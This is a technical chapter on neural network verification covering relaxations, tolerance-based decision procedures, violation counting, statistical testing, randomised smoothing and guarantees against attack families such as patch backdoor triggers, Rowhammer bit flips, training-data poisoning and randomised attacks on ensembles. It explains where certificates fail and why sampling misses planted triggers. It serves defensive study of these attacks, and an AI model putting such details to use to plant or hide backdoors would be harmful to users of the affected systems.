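Exact solvers run out of time on some networks, so many tools solve an easier problem instead. They may replace the network with a simpler set of behaviours, accept small errors or test random inputs. Each method changes the formula that the tool decides, and the new formula determines which of the tool's answers still apply to the original network.

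### Interval and linear bounds

A relaxation of a network N is a set R of input-output pairs that contains every pair (x, N(x)) and perhaps others. If φ describes the allowed inputs and ψ the acceptable outputs, the tool checks

∀x, y ( φ(x) ∧ R(x, y) ⇒ ψ(y) )

If this sentence is true, the property holds for N, because R contains every pair N can produce. If the sentence is false, the pair that violates the property may be one N never produces, so the tool must return "unknown".

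The intervals from the previous section are the cheapest relaxation and take about as much work to compute as running the network twice. But they ignore that different units depend on the same inputs. For example, the network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

always outputs 0. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic shows only that y lies between −1 and 1.

Linear bounds keep x in the formula. As in the previous section, λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 for any λ from 0 to 1, so y is at most (x + 1)/2 − λx. This bound can still reach 1 with λ = 0 or λ = 1, but with λ = ½ it is ½ for every x. The triangle relaxation, which is the tightest linear description of a single ReLU, keeps the lower lines for λ = 0 and λ = 1 together and also gives ½. To get 0, a relaxation has to cover both units together and use the fact that their values are always equal, which is called a multi-neuron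 relaxation.

| Relaxation | Bounds on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds with λ = 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Triangle | −½ to ½ |
| Multi-neuron | exactly 0 |

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a similar example with the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1, written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, because at (1, 1) it allows ReLU(0) to be as large as ½. Adding the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which holds because neither input exceeds 1, gives the exact bound of 1. A single-neuron relaxation cannot express this constraint, because the constraint involves x₂ as well as the neuron's input x₁ − x₂.

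### Why no fixed convex relaxation is exact

All these relaxations are convex, meaning that if they allow two combinations of values, they also allow every weighted average of the two. This is a mild restriction for functions of one variable. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by a ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly, and that multi-neuron relaxations can do the same for all piecewise linear functions of one variable. The triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs.

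Mao and colleagues asked whether a relaxation becomes exact if it considers enough units together. It does not, as the following network with inputs between −1 and 1 shows:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). A convex relaxation of the first layer must therefore include the midpoint (1, 1), where y = 0. The network never reaches that point, because u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1 is at most 1 whenever both units are on. The true minimum of y is 1. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000 but leaves the relaxed bound at 0.

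A relaxation that handles both layers jointly would avoid this error. But we can insert layers that pass u₁ and u₂ on unchanged, until no group of layers that the relaxation handles jointly includes both halves of the network. Mao and colleagues use this construction to prove that even a relaxation that always handles 99% of the layers jointly has an arbitrarily large error on some network. The result does not assume P ≠ NP, and it holds however long the relaxation takes to compute.

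Every ReLU network has an equivalent network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly, but constructing it means adding units that clip the output to its true range, which is what we are trying to find. The practical remedy is to split the problem into regions, as branch and bound does. Mao and colleagues show that the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation never needs more regions than a single-neuron one in the worst case, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. However, each region takes longer to bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing joint bounds only for a small set of units chosen by a heuristic.

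### The direction of error in an ∃∀ question

A relaxation errs in only one direction, but alternating quantifiers change how that error affects the final answer. For example, a trigger question has the form ∃τ ∀x ψ(N(τ, x)), where ψ holds when the output is in the target class. Relaxing the network makes the ∀x part harder to satisfy, so any τ that passes the relaxed check is a real trigger, but a trigger may still exist if none passes.

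Proving that there is no trigger means proving ∀τ ∃x ¬ψ(N(τ, x)), so for every trigger we need an actual input on which it fails. As in the previous section's loop, a finite list of inputs is enough if no trigger works on all of them.

The max network illustrates both directions. Let the trigger be a value t for x₁ between 0 and 6, let x₂ range from 0 to 10, and require an output of at least 5. For t = 5, the output is ReLU(5 − x₂) + x₂. Interval bounds only guarantee that this is at least 0, so they can't confirm the trigger. The linear bound ReLU(5 − x₂) ≥ 5 − x₂ confirms it by showing that the output is at least 5. To rule out every t from 0 to 4, we relax over the triggers instead of the inputs. We fix x₂ = 0 and compute interval bounds over t, which show that the output is at most 4.

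| Search method | If it reports a trigger | If it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| All triggers, relaxed check over all inputs | Genuine | Inconclusive |
| Some triggers, exact check over all inputs | Genuine | Inconclusive |
| All triggers, listed inputs only | May fail on other inputs | No trigger exists |
| Some triggers, listed inputs only | May fail on other inputs | Inconclusive |

A detector that optimises a patch by gradient descent on a sample of images belongs in the last row, so neither of its answers is a proof. For ∀∃ questions such as universal vulnerability, the roles are reversed, so a relaxed check can disprove the property but not prove it.

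### Allowing a tolerance

For networks with smooth activations, nobody knows whether exact verification is decidable, as the sixth section explained. Bournez and colleagues therefore define δ-robust verification, which allows for small errors. Given a forbidden output region and a number δ > 0, the algorithm must answer

- "yes" if some allowed input has an output within δ of the forbidden region,
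- "no" if every output is more than 2δ away from it.

In the remaining cases, either answer is acceptable. Suppose outputs of 0.9 or more are forbidden and δ = 0.01. The answer must be "yes" if some output reaches 0.89 and "no" if all outputs stay below 0.88. A "no" therefore proves the network is safe, but a "yes" may be a false alarm, for example when the highest output is 0.885.

This problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, even with six units per layer. To verify a "yes", a checker takes a proposed input, computes the output to within δ/4, and accepts if the result is at most 1.5δ from the forbidden region. The tolerance makes the problem decidable, but no easier than exact verification of ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues also show how to translate any quantifier-free linear specification, such as one with two separate forbidden intervals, into a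 single reachability question.

Tolerances work with alternating quantifiers too. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, studied sentences whose quantifiers have bounded ranges and whose functions a computer can approximate to any precision. Their algorithm returns one of two answers:

- The sentence is true.
- The sentence becomes false if we strengthen it by δ, which means replacing each condition t > 0 by t > δ, and t ≥ 0 by t ≥ δ.

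Both answers can be correct at once, in which case the algorithm may return either. For a question about a trigger's margin, the second answer means that no trigger makes the target class win by more than δ on every input. This is more informative than a failed search with a relaxation, though a trigger with a smaller margin could still exist. If we need to be certain that no trigger exists, we can instead use the version that weakens the sentence. It returns either "the sentence is false" or "the weakened sentence is true".

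Gao and colleagues prove that, for functions computable in polynomial time, deciding a sentence with k blocks of quantifiers that starts with ∃ is in Σₖᵖ if we allow a tolerance. With a tolerance, a trigger question about a sigmoid network is therefore in Σ₂ᵖ, the same class as the exact question about a ReLU network.

Solvers based on this idea exist for formulas with only ∃ quantifiers. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) explains that when such a solver searches for a counterexample, the answer "unsat" proves safety. The answer "δ-sat" means that the system is unsafe or would become unsafe after a small numerical change. In the ∃∀ loop from the previous section, if the verifier accepts a nearly bad input as a counterexample, the current candidate may still pass on that input, and the loop can propose the same candidate forever. *Delta-Decision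 Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018) controls the errors on both sides to guarantee an answer within the tolerance.

### Estimating the worst-case output

Verification remains hard if we ask for a network's largest output to within a fixed error instead of a yes or no. The network g from the second section has a maximum of 1 if a formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. Any estimate with an error below ½ would distinguish the two cases, so computing one is NP-hard. The same is true of an estimate within any constant factor of the maximum.

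Restricting the architecture helps little. Bournez and colleagues prove that estimating the worst-case output to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard for ReLU networks with four units per layer. If such a network runs in a loop with no time limit, no algorithm can make this estimate. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves NP-hardness for a fixed error even when networks with four units per layer have a single input between 0 and 1. The function such a network computes can be plotted, but its number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For shallow networks, Froese and colleagues show that estimating the worst-case output to within any constant factor has the same lower bound on running time, in terms of the number of inputs, as exact verification.

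A proportional error is more lenient than a fixed one when a network's outputs are large, but Soltanalian's network from the second section shows that allowing a small proportional error does not make the problem easy either. In that example, the maximum was either 200 or at most 180, so any estimate with an error below 10, or 5% of 200, would tell the two cases apart.

Robustness tools often report a radius r within which they can prove no attack exists. If the closest attack is at distance r₀, the ratio r₀/r measures how much the tool underestimates the network's robustness. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, when perturbations are measured in Manhattan distance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below about ln n unless P = NP, where n is the number of units in the network. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2.

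### Counting violations

Some properties are bound to fail on a few inputs, so it is useful to count the failures. With inputs of zeros and ones, the clause-counting network reaches its maximum for each assignment that makes all clauses true, which is five of the eight inputs for the three-clause formula. Counting these inputs is therefore as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, the standard complete problem for #P.

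Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, prove that exact counting is #P-hard for binarised networks, which have weights of −1 and 1 and step activations. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that counting the inputs with output 0 is #P-complete for networks of width 3, if the inputs must be valid base-4 codes like those in the sixth section. A theorem by Seinosuke Toda implies that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to exact counts could decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so exact counting is at least as hard as any of the alternating questions in the earlier sections.

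Approximate counts are easier to obtain. Baluta and colleagues ask for an estimate r of the true count c such that

c/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)·c

with probability at least 1 − α. This is still hard, because the estimate must be 0 exactly when there are no violations. A fast randomised algorithm would therefore also solve NP-complete problems. Their tool NPAQ instead calls a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to Boolean formulas. It uses a random hash function to sort the possible inputs into many groups of similar size, and the solver lists all violations in one group. If there are 1,024 groups and one contains 70 violations, the estimate is 71,680. Repeating this with new hash functions raises the confidence.

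NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each, on networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. For networks with a planted trigger, the trigger's success rate on test images could be quite different from the rate NPAQ computed over all possible inputs carrying it.

### Estimating a probability from samples

Random testing scales to much larger networks because it only has to run them. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability of a violation when inputs are drawn from a chosen distribution, instead of determining whether one exists. Finding a violation still proves that the property fails, but finding none gives only a statistical guarantee.

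Suppose the violation probability is at least p. Then N independent samples all miss with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ. To conclude with 99% confidence that the probability is below 0.1%, we need

0.999ᴺ ≤ 0.01

which holds from N = 4,603 onwards, if none of the samples is a violation. This number does not depend on the size of the network or on how many inputs it has. It does depend on p, and for a probability of one in a million we need about 4.6 million samples.

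A backdoor is a violation that sampling can miss. If the trigger is one particular pattern in a 3 × 3 patch with 256 grey levels per pixel, a uniformly random image has a one in 4.7 × 10²¹ chance of containing it. No realistic number of samples would find it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. The guarantee therefore suits accidental failures, provided that the chosen distribution resembles the inputs the network will receive.

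Webb and colleagues reach rarer events with a method called multi-level splitting. It uses a score that measures how close an input is to a violation:

1. Draw random inputs and keep the highest-scoring fraction, say a tenth.
2. Copy these inputs and change the copies at random, while keeping their scores above the level reached so far.
3. Repeat until the inputs violate the property, and multiply the fractions.

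Estimating a probability of one in a billion then takes about nine rounds instead of billions of samples. The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the violation, and a backdoor that reacts only to the exact patch doesn't produce one. If there is no violation, the rounds would continue forever, so the algorithm stops and returns 0 once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold. A result of 0 doesn't prove that there is no violation, because the estimate may be wrong.

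Sampling can also remove a quantifier alternation. Suppose we look for a trigger among the 512 black-and-white fillings of a 3 × 3 patch and draw 10,839 random images. A filling that fails on more than 0.1% of all images works on every sampled image with probability at most 0.999¹⁰⁸³⁹. The probability that any of the 512 fillings does this is at most 512 times as large, which is still less than 0.01. So with 99% confidence, every filling that works on the sample works on at least 99.9% of all images. For 256 grey levels, 54,485 images are enough, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of fillings. Finding a filling that works on a given list of images is in NP, whereas the exact question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. However, the trigger found this way may fail on up to 0.1% of all images.

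### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing combines sampling with a guarantee against every small perturbation, but it has to change the classifier. The smoothed version of a classifier f adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input value and returns the class that f chooses most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if f chooses class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p > ½, the smoothed classifier returns A for every input within Euclidean distance

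σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The proof uses the worst possible f. Moving x by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. The probability of class A falls fastest if f assigns A to everything on one side of a flat boundary and the copies move straight towards that boundary. The probability is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above ½ as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

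Suppose σ = 0.25 and f chooses A on all of 4,603 noisy copies. By the earlier calculation, p is at least 0.999 with 99% confidence, so the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 3.09, or about 0.77. A thousand times as many samples would raise the radius only to about 1.19. The sample is used only to estimate p, and the theorem covers all perturbations within the radius, so the guarantee rules out even rare harmful ones.

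The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not f, and it can be wrong in 1% of cases. It also covers only one input at a time, and the noise can make the classifier less accurate. For large images, a Euclidean radius allows only a tiny change to each value if the change is spread evenly. If all 150,528 input values of VGGNet16 change by the same amount, a radius of 0.77 allows a change of about 0.002 each, or half a grey level.

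### Proving a certifier sound for every network

The guarantees from relaxations depend on correct rules for computing bounds. A certifier is a program that applies these rules, and it is sound only if its guarantees hold for every network it might receive. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that proves soundness automatically.

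A certifier processes a network one operation at a time. By induction, it is therefore enough to show that if the bounds on an operation's inputs are correct, so are the new bounds on its output. ProveSound represents the operation and the units it refers to by a small symbolic network, in which all values, weights and bounds are variables. An SMT solver then checks the rule. For the upper line of a ReLU, the condition is

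∀l, u, z ( l < 0 < u ∧ l ≤ z ≤ u ⇒ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) )

These three variables cover every ReLU that can switch, in any network. If a developer forgets the constant term and writes u·z/(u − l), the solver can return l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the faulty bound is ½ and the true value is 1. ProveSound verified the ReLU rules for two modified versions of a popular certifier in under four seconds and found randomly inserted bugs in under half a second.

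The method that Singh and colleagues describe as covering arbitrary networks handles any depth and any pattern of connections, but its rule for weighted sums needs a limit on the number of units per layer. They tested limits of up to 8,192 units, which allows more than 64 million weights in each layer.

Quantifying over all networks is manageable here because the formula has only ∀ quantifiers and splits into conditions on single operations. The minimality question from the fourth section does not split this way, because each smaller network may differ from the original on a different input.

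ProveSound checks a certifier's mathematical rules over the real numbers, not the software that implements them, so a certifier with proven rules can still give wrong answers because of a programming mistake or rounding. Rules for sigmoid and tanh are harder to check because the solver's queries would involve the exponential function and may be undecidable.

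## What is guaranteed when only a chosen attack family is covered?

Every guarantee in the earlier sections covers a particular set of attacks, such as perturbations of at most ε. This explicitly described set is the attack family F. Its members may change the input, the stored weights or the training data. If N_A(x) is the output on x after attack A, most such guarantees have the form

∀A ∈ F ∀x ( x is allowed ⇒ N_A(x) is acceptable )

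### What follows from the guarantee

The guarantee for an attack family F also holds for every subset of F. Guarantees for two families together cover their union, but not attacks that apply both to the same input. Suppose a classifier changes class at 0.5 and the input is 0.3. Neither a brightness change of up to 0.15 nor noise of up to 0.15 changes the class, but together they can raise the input to 0.6, which does.

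The guarantee extends to an attack outside F if, on each input, some member of F produces the same result. The matching member can differ between inputs. This is why a network that withstands every constant perturbation in a set also withstands every adversary network whose outputs stay in that set, as described in the fourth section. Likewise, a guarantee for changes of at most ε in the max norm covers all changes of at most ε in Manhattan distance, because no coordinate can change by more than the total.

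The guarantee implies nothing about attacks outside the chosen family. Suppose it covers a max-norm ball around an image, and an attack produces a point z outside the ball. Then z violates one of the inequalities that define the ball, say a·x ≤ b. As with the watermark thief in the fourth section, we can add a large multiple of ReLU(a·x − b) to the score of a wrong class. This term is zero throughout the ball, so the altered network keeps the same guarantee, but a large enough multiple makes it misclassify z.

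In guarantees about triggers, the quantifiers come in a different order. "No trigger in F works on every input" means that for every trigger there is an input on which it fails. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who picks the trigger after seeing the input. The three-clause network from the third section has no trigger among its four patches of zeros and ones, because each patch fails for some c. But an attacker can use the patch (0, 0) when c is at most ½ and (1, 0) when c is larger. The clause count is then 2, below the threshold of 2.5, so the attack succeeds for every c.

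### How the choice of family changes the cost

If an attacker can flip k of the B bits that store a network's weights, there are B!/(k!(B − k)!) possible attacks. The table uses a network with 129,900 parameters of eight bits each, or 1,039,200 bits.

| Family | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Nine-pixel patch, two values per pixel | 512 |
| Nine-pixel patch, 256 values per pixel | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| One flipped bit | 1.04 million |
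| Two flipped bits | 5.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 13 flipped bits | 2.6 × 10⁶⁸ |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of attacks. A max-norm ball contains infinitely many perturbations, yet a single co-NP question covers them all, because a few linear inequalities describe the ball. Checking attacks one by one helps only when there are few of them. As in the third section, this works for the 512 fillings but not for patches that grow with the network.

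### Changes to the input

The solvers in the seventh section handle norm-bounded perturbations best, on networks of up to 138 million parameters. A narrower family can be much easier to verify. Suppose an attacker can only change the brightness of a given image by adding the same number b to every pixel, with b between −0.1 and 0.1. The max-norm ball of radius 0.1 includes these changes, but for a 28 × 28 pixel image it has 784 unknowns, compared with one for the brightness family.

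In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches at most once as b increases. Between these switching points, the difference between any two class scores is linear in b. With 100 hidden units, checking the whole range therefore takes at most 102 runs of the network, one at each switching point and one at each end of the range. This shortcut fails for deep networks, which can be hard to verify even with a single input, as explained in the second section.

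Other manipulations lie outside small norm balls. For example, shifting an image by one pixel can turn a white pixel black, the largest change a pixel can undergo. We can check all four one-pixel shifts by running the network four times. But testing individual manipulations guarantees nothing about the ones we didn't test, so a network that is correct after rotations of 1° and 2° may still fail at 1.5°.

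### Patch triggers

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) covers patches of a given shape at any position, provided the attacker uses the same pixel values and position for every image. The method checks whether some patch forces the target class on every image in a finite set X. If none does, no such patch can work on all inputs, because it would also work on the images in X. This holds for any X, wherever its images come from.

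Restricting the check to X also lowers its complexity. Proving that no patch works on all inputs is Π₂ᵖ-complete, but proving that no patch works on a given list of inputs is only in co-NP. This does not contradict Wurm's result about robustness queries in the third section, because the check is inconclusive if some patch works on all of X.

A 3 × 3 patch has 676 possible positions on a 28 × 28 image. At each position, Pham and Sun treat the nine pixels as unknowns between 0 and 1 and compute linear bounds on the network's outputs for every image in X. A solver then looks for one filling, a set of values for the nine pixels, that satisfies the constraints from all the images. Because the unknowns are continuous, one query covers every filling at that position. A single image can rule out the position if its bounds show that another class always scores higher than the target. The linear bounds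 are a relaxation, so a filling that the solver finds may not work on the real network. The method therefore tests it there and, if it fails, searches for a genuine trigger by optimisation.

The experiment used 51 handwritten-digit classifiers and the first 100 test images, excluding those that a network misclassified or already put in the target class. For 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target class, the method proved that no single 3 × 3 patch worked on all the remaining images. These included every combination for the six larger networks. One of those networks had 1,024 units per layer, and verifying it took about four hours per target class.

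*VPN*, a tool by Sun, Usman and colleagues, turns the same kind of question into queries for general verifiers such as Marabou. Counterexamples are possible triggers, which the researchers confirm by testing. Some triggers found on a small network also worked on a larger, better-trained one, which shows that the larger network is vulnerable. However, a proof that the small network has no trigger would not rule out triggers in the larger one.

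Another approach is to guarantee detection. *CBD*, by Xiang, Xiong and Li, presents a backdoor detector and a condition under which it is guaranteed to detect an attack. F consists of the attacks that meet this condition, so the absence of an alarm does not rule out other attacks.

### Triggers that sometimes fail

Real backdoors usually fail on some images, but the check on X rules out only patches that work on every image in X. A patch that works on 95% of images has a 0.6% chance of working on all 100 images in a random sample. The check could therefore easily miss a very effective backdoor.

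Pham and Sun deal with this by repeating the check on small random batches of images. If a patch works on at least 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random batch with probability at least 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The check can then rule out every patch on at most 41% of batches. If it does so on clearly more than 41%, we can conclude that no patch works on at least 90% of images.

A sequential test with error rates of 1% determines when there is enough evidence. For one network and one target class, it stopped after 95 batches, the minimum possible with these settings, so every batch must have excluded all patches. The test takes this many batches because it is set to distinguish a rate of 40% from 42%. Six batches are enough if the number is fixed in advance. If the network has a 90% trigger, the probability that all six exclude it is at most 0.41⁶, which is below 0.5%.

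The sequential method excluded 90% triggers for all ten classes in three of six networks and for nine classes in a fourth. In another network, trained on clean data, the method found patches that worked on at least 80% of images for two target classes, so a trigger can exist without anyone planting it. Like the sampling guarantees in the previous section, the statistical guarantee holds only for images like those tested.

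### When a larger patch does not cover a smaller one

Pham and Sun suggest covering triggers of unknown shape by checking a square large enough to contain them. This works for triggers that succeed on every possible input, but not for triggers that only have to succeed on the images in X. Take a network with three inputs, t, z and w, that chooses the target class when

t − |w − z| > ½

Let X contain two images, one with z = w = 0 and the other with z = w = 1, and let t be 0 in both. Setting t to 1 forces the target class on both images, so this single pixel is a trigger. A patch that covers both t and z must give z the same value in both images, but the first image requires z < ½ and the second requires z > ½, so a check of this patch finds no trigger.

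The larger patch cannot reproduce the effect of the smaller one because it overwrites a pixel that the smaller one leaves unchanged. Checking every shape inside the square separately covers the smaller patches too, but a 3 × 3 square contains 511 shapes.

### Flipped bits in a quantised network

An attacker can sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, a technique called Rowhammer. Flipping the first bit of an eight-bit weight can change it from 85 to −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that flip up to four bits of a single weight or bias, combined with every input in a given region.

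The attacker can choose only from finitely many values for each parameter, so this problem avoids the difficulties with real weights from the fifth section. Finding a harmful flip is NP-complete, and proving that there is none is therefore co-NP-complete. (The paper's theorem calls the second problem NP-complete, but it is a harmful flip that has a short proof.)

Their tool, BFAVerifier, first tries to clear each parameter with a relaxation:

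1. Find an interval that contains every value the flips can produce. For a four-bit weight of −1, a single flip can give 7, −2, −3 or −5.
2. Split the interval by sign. Here this gives the value 7 and the range from −5 to −1, and it excludes the numbers from 0 to 6, which no flip produces.
3. Compute linear bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every weight in the interval and every allowed input.
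4. If the bounds are too loose, halve the interval and try again.

Parameters that remain unresolved go into a mixed-integer program with a 0/1 variable for each value a flip can produce. The program has to multiply these variables by the values of units, which linear constraints can express exactly because the unit values are bounded. On a sample of parameters from eight-bit networks, the relaxation took about 15 GPU hours, compared with 488 for checking each possible flip separately.

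The table shows the results for some of the complete checks. All the networks satisfied their specifications before any bits flipped.

| Networks | Questions | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Six small digit classifiers, one flip, unperturbed images | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digit classifiers, three layers of 100 units | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
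| Digit classifiers, five layers of 100 units | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

The tool answered all 2,160 questions about small digit classifiers and found harmful bit flips in many cases, as the second row shows, although Zhang and colleagues write that it verified the absence of attacks in all of them. They restrict the method to quantised networks because a flip in a floating-point number can be far more damaging. Changing one bit of the exponent can turn 0.078125 into about 2.7 × 10³⁷.

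A network can fail the check even if almost all its parameters are safe. For the collision-avoidance networks, the relaxation alone proved between 98.0% and 99.9% of parameters safe on average. An engineer could make F smaller by storing the remaining few in protected memory, and the guarantee would then hold for flips in all the others. The parameters that need protection depend on the input region, so a system with several regions must protect every parameter that needs it in any of them.

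The family excludes attacks on two or more parameters. The network with 129,900 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which is correct only if the number of attacked parameters also grows. The restriction matters because *The Weight of a Bit*, a 2026 paper on fault attacks, cites an attack that reduced a quantised classifier's accuracy to about 0% by flipping around 13 bits.

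### Poisoned training data

The trigger checks above examine a finished network, whereas a certificate against poisoning covers changes an attacker could have made to the training data. Here F is the set of networks that training could have produced if the attacker had changed at most r examples, and the certificate guarantees that they all put a given input in the same class. This guarantee does not depend on the shape of a trigger, but it requires that nobody has tampered with the training program or the finished weights.

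If training is deterministic, takes polynomial time and uses finite precision, this problem is in co-NP. A counterexample is an altered training set that changes the predicted class, and we can check it by retraining on that set. Trying every possibility is rarely practical, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten labels out of 1,000.

A model with a single weight w shows the difference between exact and relaxed certificates. Suppose w starts at 0, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way towards the average label of 100 examples:

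w ← w − 0.1·(w − average)

If an attacker changes one label by up to 1, the average and the final weight each change by at most 0.01. Suppose the class changes at w = 0.5 and clean training ends at w = 0.55. An exact analysis then shows that changing four labels by up to 1 each cannot change the class, because the weight stays at or above 0.51.

A relaxed certificate instead keeps an interval for the weight w and updates it at each step. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of w in the update formula as independent, so the uncertainty in w grows by 10% per step when it should shrink by 10%. After 100 steps, the bound for one altered label is still sound, but it is useless because it is ±138 instead of ±0.01.

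In 2024, Philip Sosnin and colleagues published relaxed certificates that bound all the weights gradient training could reach. That year, Mahalakshmi Sabanayagam, Lukas Gosch and colleagues published an exact certificate for altered labels. It applies to very wide networks, whose training the neural tangent kernel approximates closely enough to turn certification into a mixed-integer program. The approximation is less accurate for networks of ordinary width, so the certificate may not be exact for them.

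We can avoid analysing the training by changing the classifier. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020 to divide the training data into separate parts, train one network on each part and let the networks vote. Each poisoned example can then affect only the network trained on its part. If 100 networks vote 80 to 20 for a class, an attacker who adds or removes up to 29 examples cannot change the result, because at least 51 votes remain. This also covers backdoors, but it guarantees only that poisoning cannot change the vote on an image with a trigger. The vote may still be wrong, and each network trains on only a hundredth of the data.

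Randomised smoothing over the training data is another option, though it was very limited at first. According to Pham and Sun, a 2020 certificate of this kind covered only two-pixel triggers on a two-layer network with two classes, with pixels rounded to 0 or 1.

### Randomised attacks on several classifiers

A defender can also keep several classifiers and not reveal which one will handle an input. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers who respond by choosing a perturbation at random. An attack's value is its expected error rate against the classifier that withstands it best. The ensemble is robust if every randomised attack with perturbations of at most ε in Manhattan distance has a value below a threshold α.

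Suppose the input is 0, ε is 2, and there are two classifiers, one wrong on inputs below −1 and the other wrong on inputs above 1. Any single perturbation fools at most one classifier, so the attack's value is 0. An attacker who chooses between −1.5 and 1.5 with equal probability fools each classifier half the time, which raises the value to ½. A guarantee against every fixed perturbation therefore doesn't cover random mixtures of perturbations. It would if there were only one classifier, because a mixture of attacks that all fail also fails.

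Finding a randomised attack with a given value is NP-hard even when the attack may only make small perturbations to a few given images. Gross and colleagues prove this by reducing from reachability for a single network. They encode the condition that an output g lies between ℓ and u with two classifiers, one that errs exactly when g ≥ ℓ and one that errs exactly when g ≤ u. A perturbation fools both classifiers if and only if it satisfies the condition.

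They also show that, with n images and c classifiers, an attacker never needs to mix more than (n + 1)^c perturbation plans, each of which assigns one perturbation to every image. For four images and three classifiers, this limit is 125. A standard result about zero-sum games lowers it to c, or three in this example. The smaller limit also places the problem in NP, which the original limit does not do because it is exponential in c. We can guess c plans and the activation patterns they produce, then use linear programs to check that the perturbations exist and to find the best probabilities. The problem is therefore NP-complete, and proving robustness is co-NP-complete.

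In the experiments, one ensemble of three digit classifiers counts as robust for α = 0.9 on four images, but the solver considered mixtures of only two plans, so the result holds only for attackers who mix two plans. If every plan leaves at least one classifier correct on one image, two plans can reach a value of at most 0.875, while three can reach 0.917, which is above the threshold.

The experiments used ensembles of two or three networks and up to four images of at most 10 × 10 pixels. A mixed-integer solver settled most of the published examples within about two minutes, but the robust ones all had an ε of 0.1 or less. For larger ε, the solver found attacks with a value of 1 on ensembles where the best attack designed for a single classifier reached 0.25 to 0.75. Testing an ensemble only with attacks designed for single classifiers can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

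### The families compared

The complexity classes in the table refer to proving the guarantee for ReLU networks.

| Family | Guarantee | Class | What lies outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input changes within a max-norm or Manhattan ball | No change in the ball alters the class | co-NP-complete | Larger changes, most shifts and rotations |
| Patches, all inputs | No patch works on every input | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Triggers that sometimes fail or depend on the input |
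| Patches, listed images | No patch works on every listed image | co-NP-complete | The same, and patches of other shapes |
| Bit flips in one parameter | No flip causes a violation on an allowed input | co-NP-complete | Flips in two or more parameters |
| Up to r poisoned examples | No poisoning alters the class of a given input | in co-NP at finite precision | More poisoned examples, tampering with the training program or weights |
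| Randomised attacks on an ensemble | Every mixture has a value below α | co-NP-complete | Larger perturbations, other images |

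## What does testing against trained adversaries show?

The guarantees in the previous section come from proofs about every attack in a family. For large networks and complicated opponents, developers usually search for a successful attack instead, either by running an attack algorithm or by training a second network to make the first one fail.

Let V(N, A) be a network N's average score against an adversary A, such as the share of games it wins. The worst-case score over a family F is the smallest V(N, A) for any A in F. Each adversary we try from F gives an upper bound on this score. If N wins only 9% of its games against one adversary, its worst-case score is at most 9%, and further tests can't raise that bound. The worst-case score could still be zero even if N beats a hundred adversaries, because F may contain a stronger one we haven't tried.

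A search can miss an attack even on a tiny network. Suppose y = ReLU(x − 0.9), and y must be 0 for every x between 0 and 1. A gradient search that starts at x = 0.5 never moves, because small changes to x there have no effect on y. An exact solver finds a counterexample, such as x = 1.

If we train 20 adversaries independently with the same procedure and all of them fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 14% of such training runs would succeed. This bound does not apply to an attacker who uses a different procedure or a larger budget.

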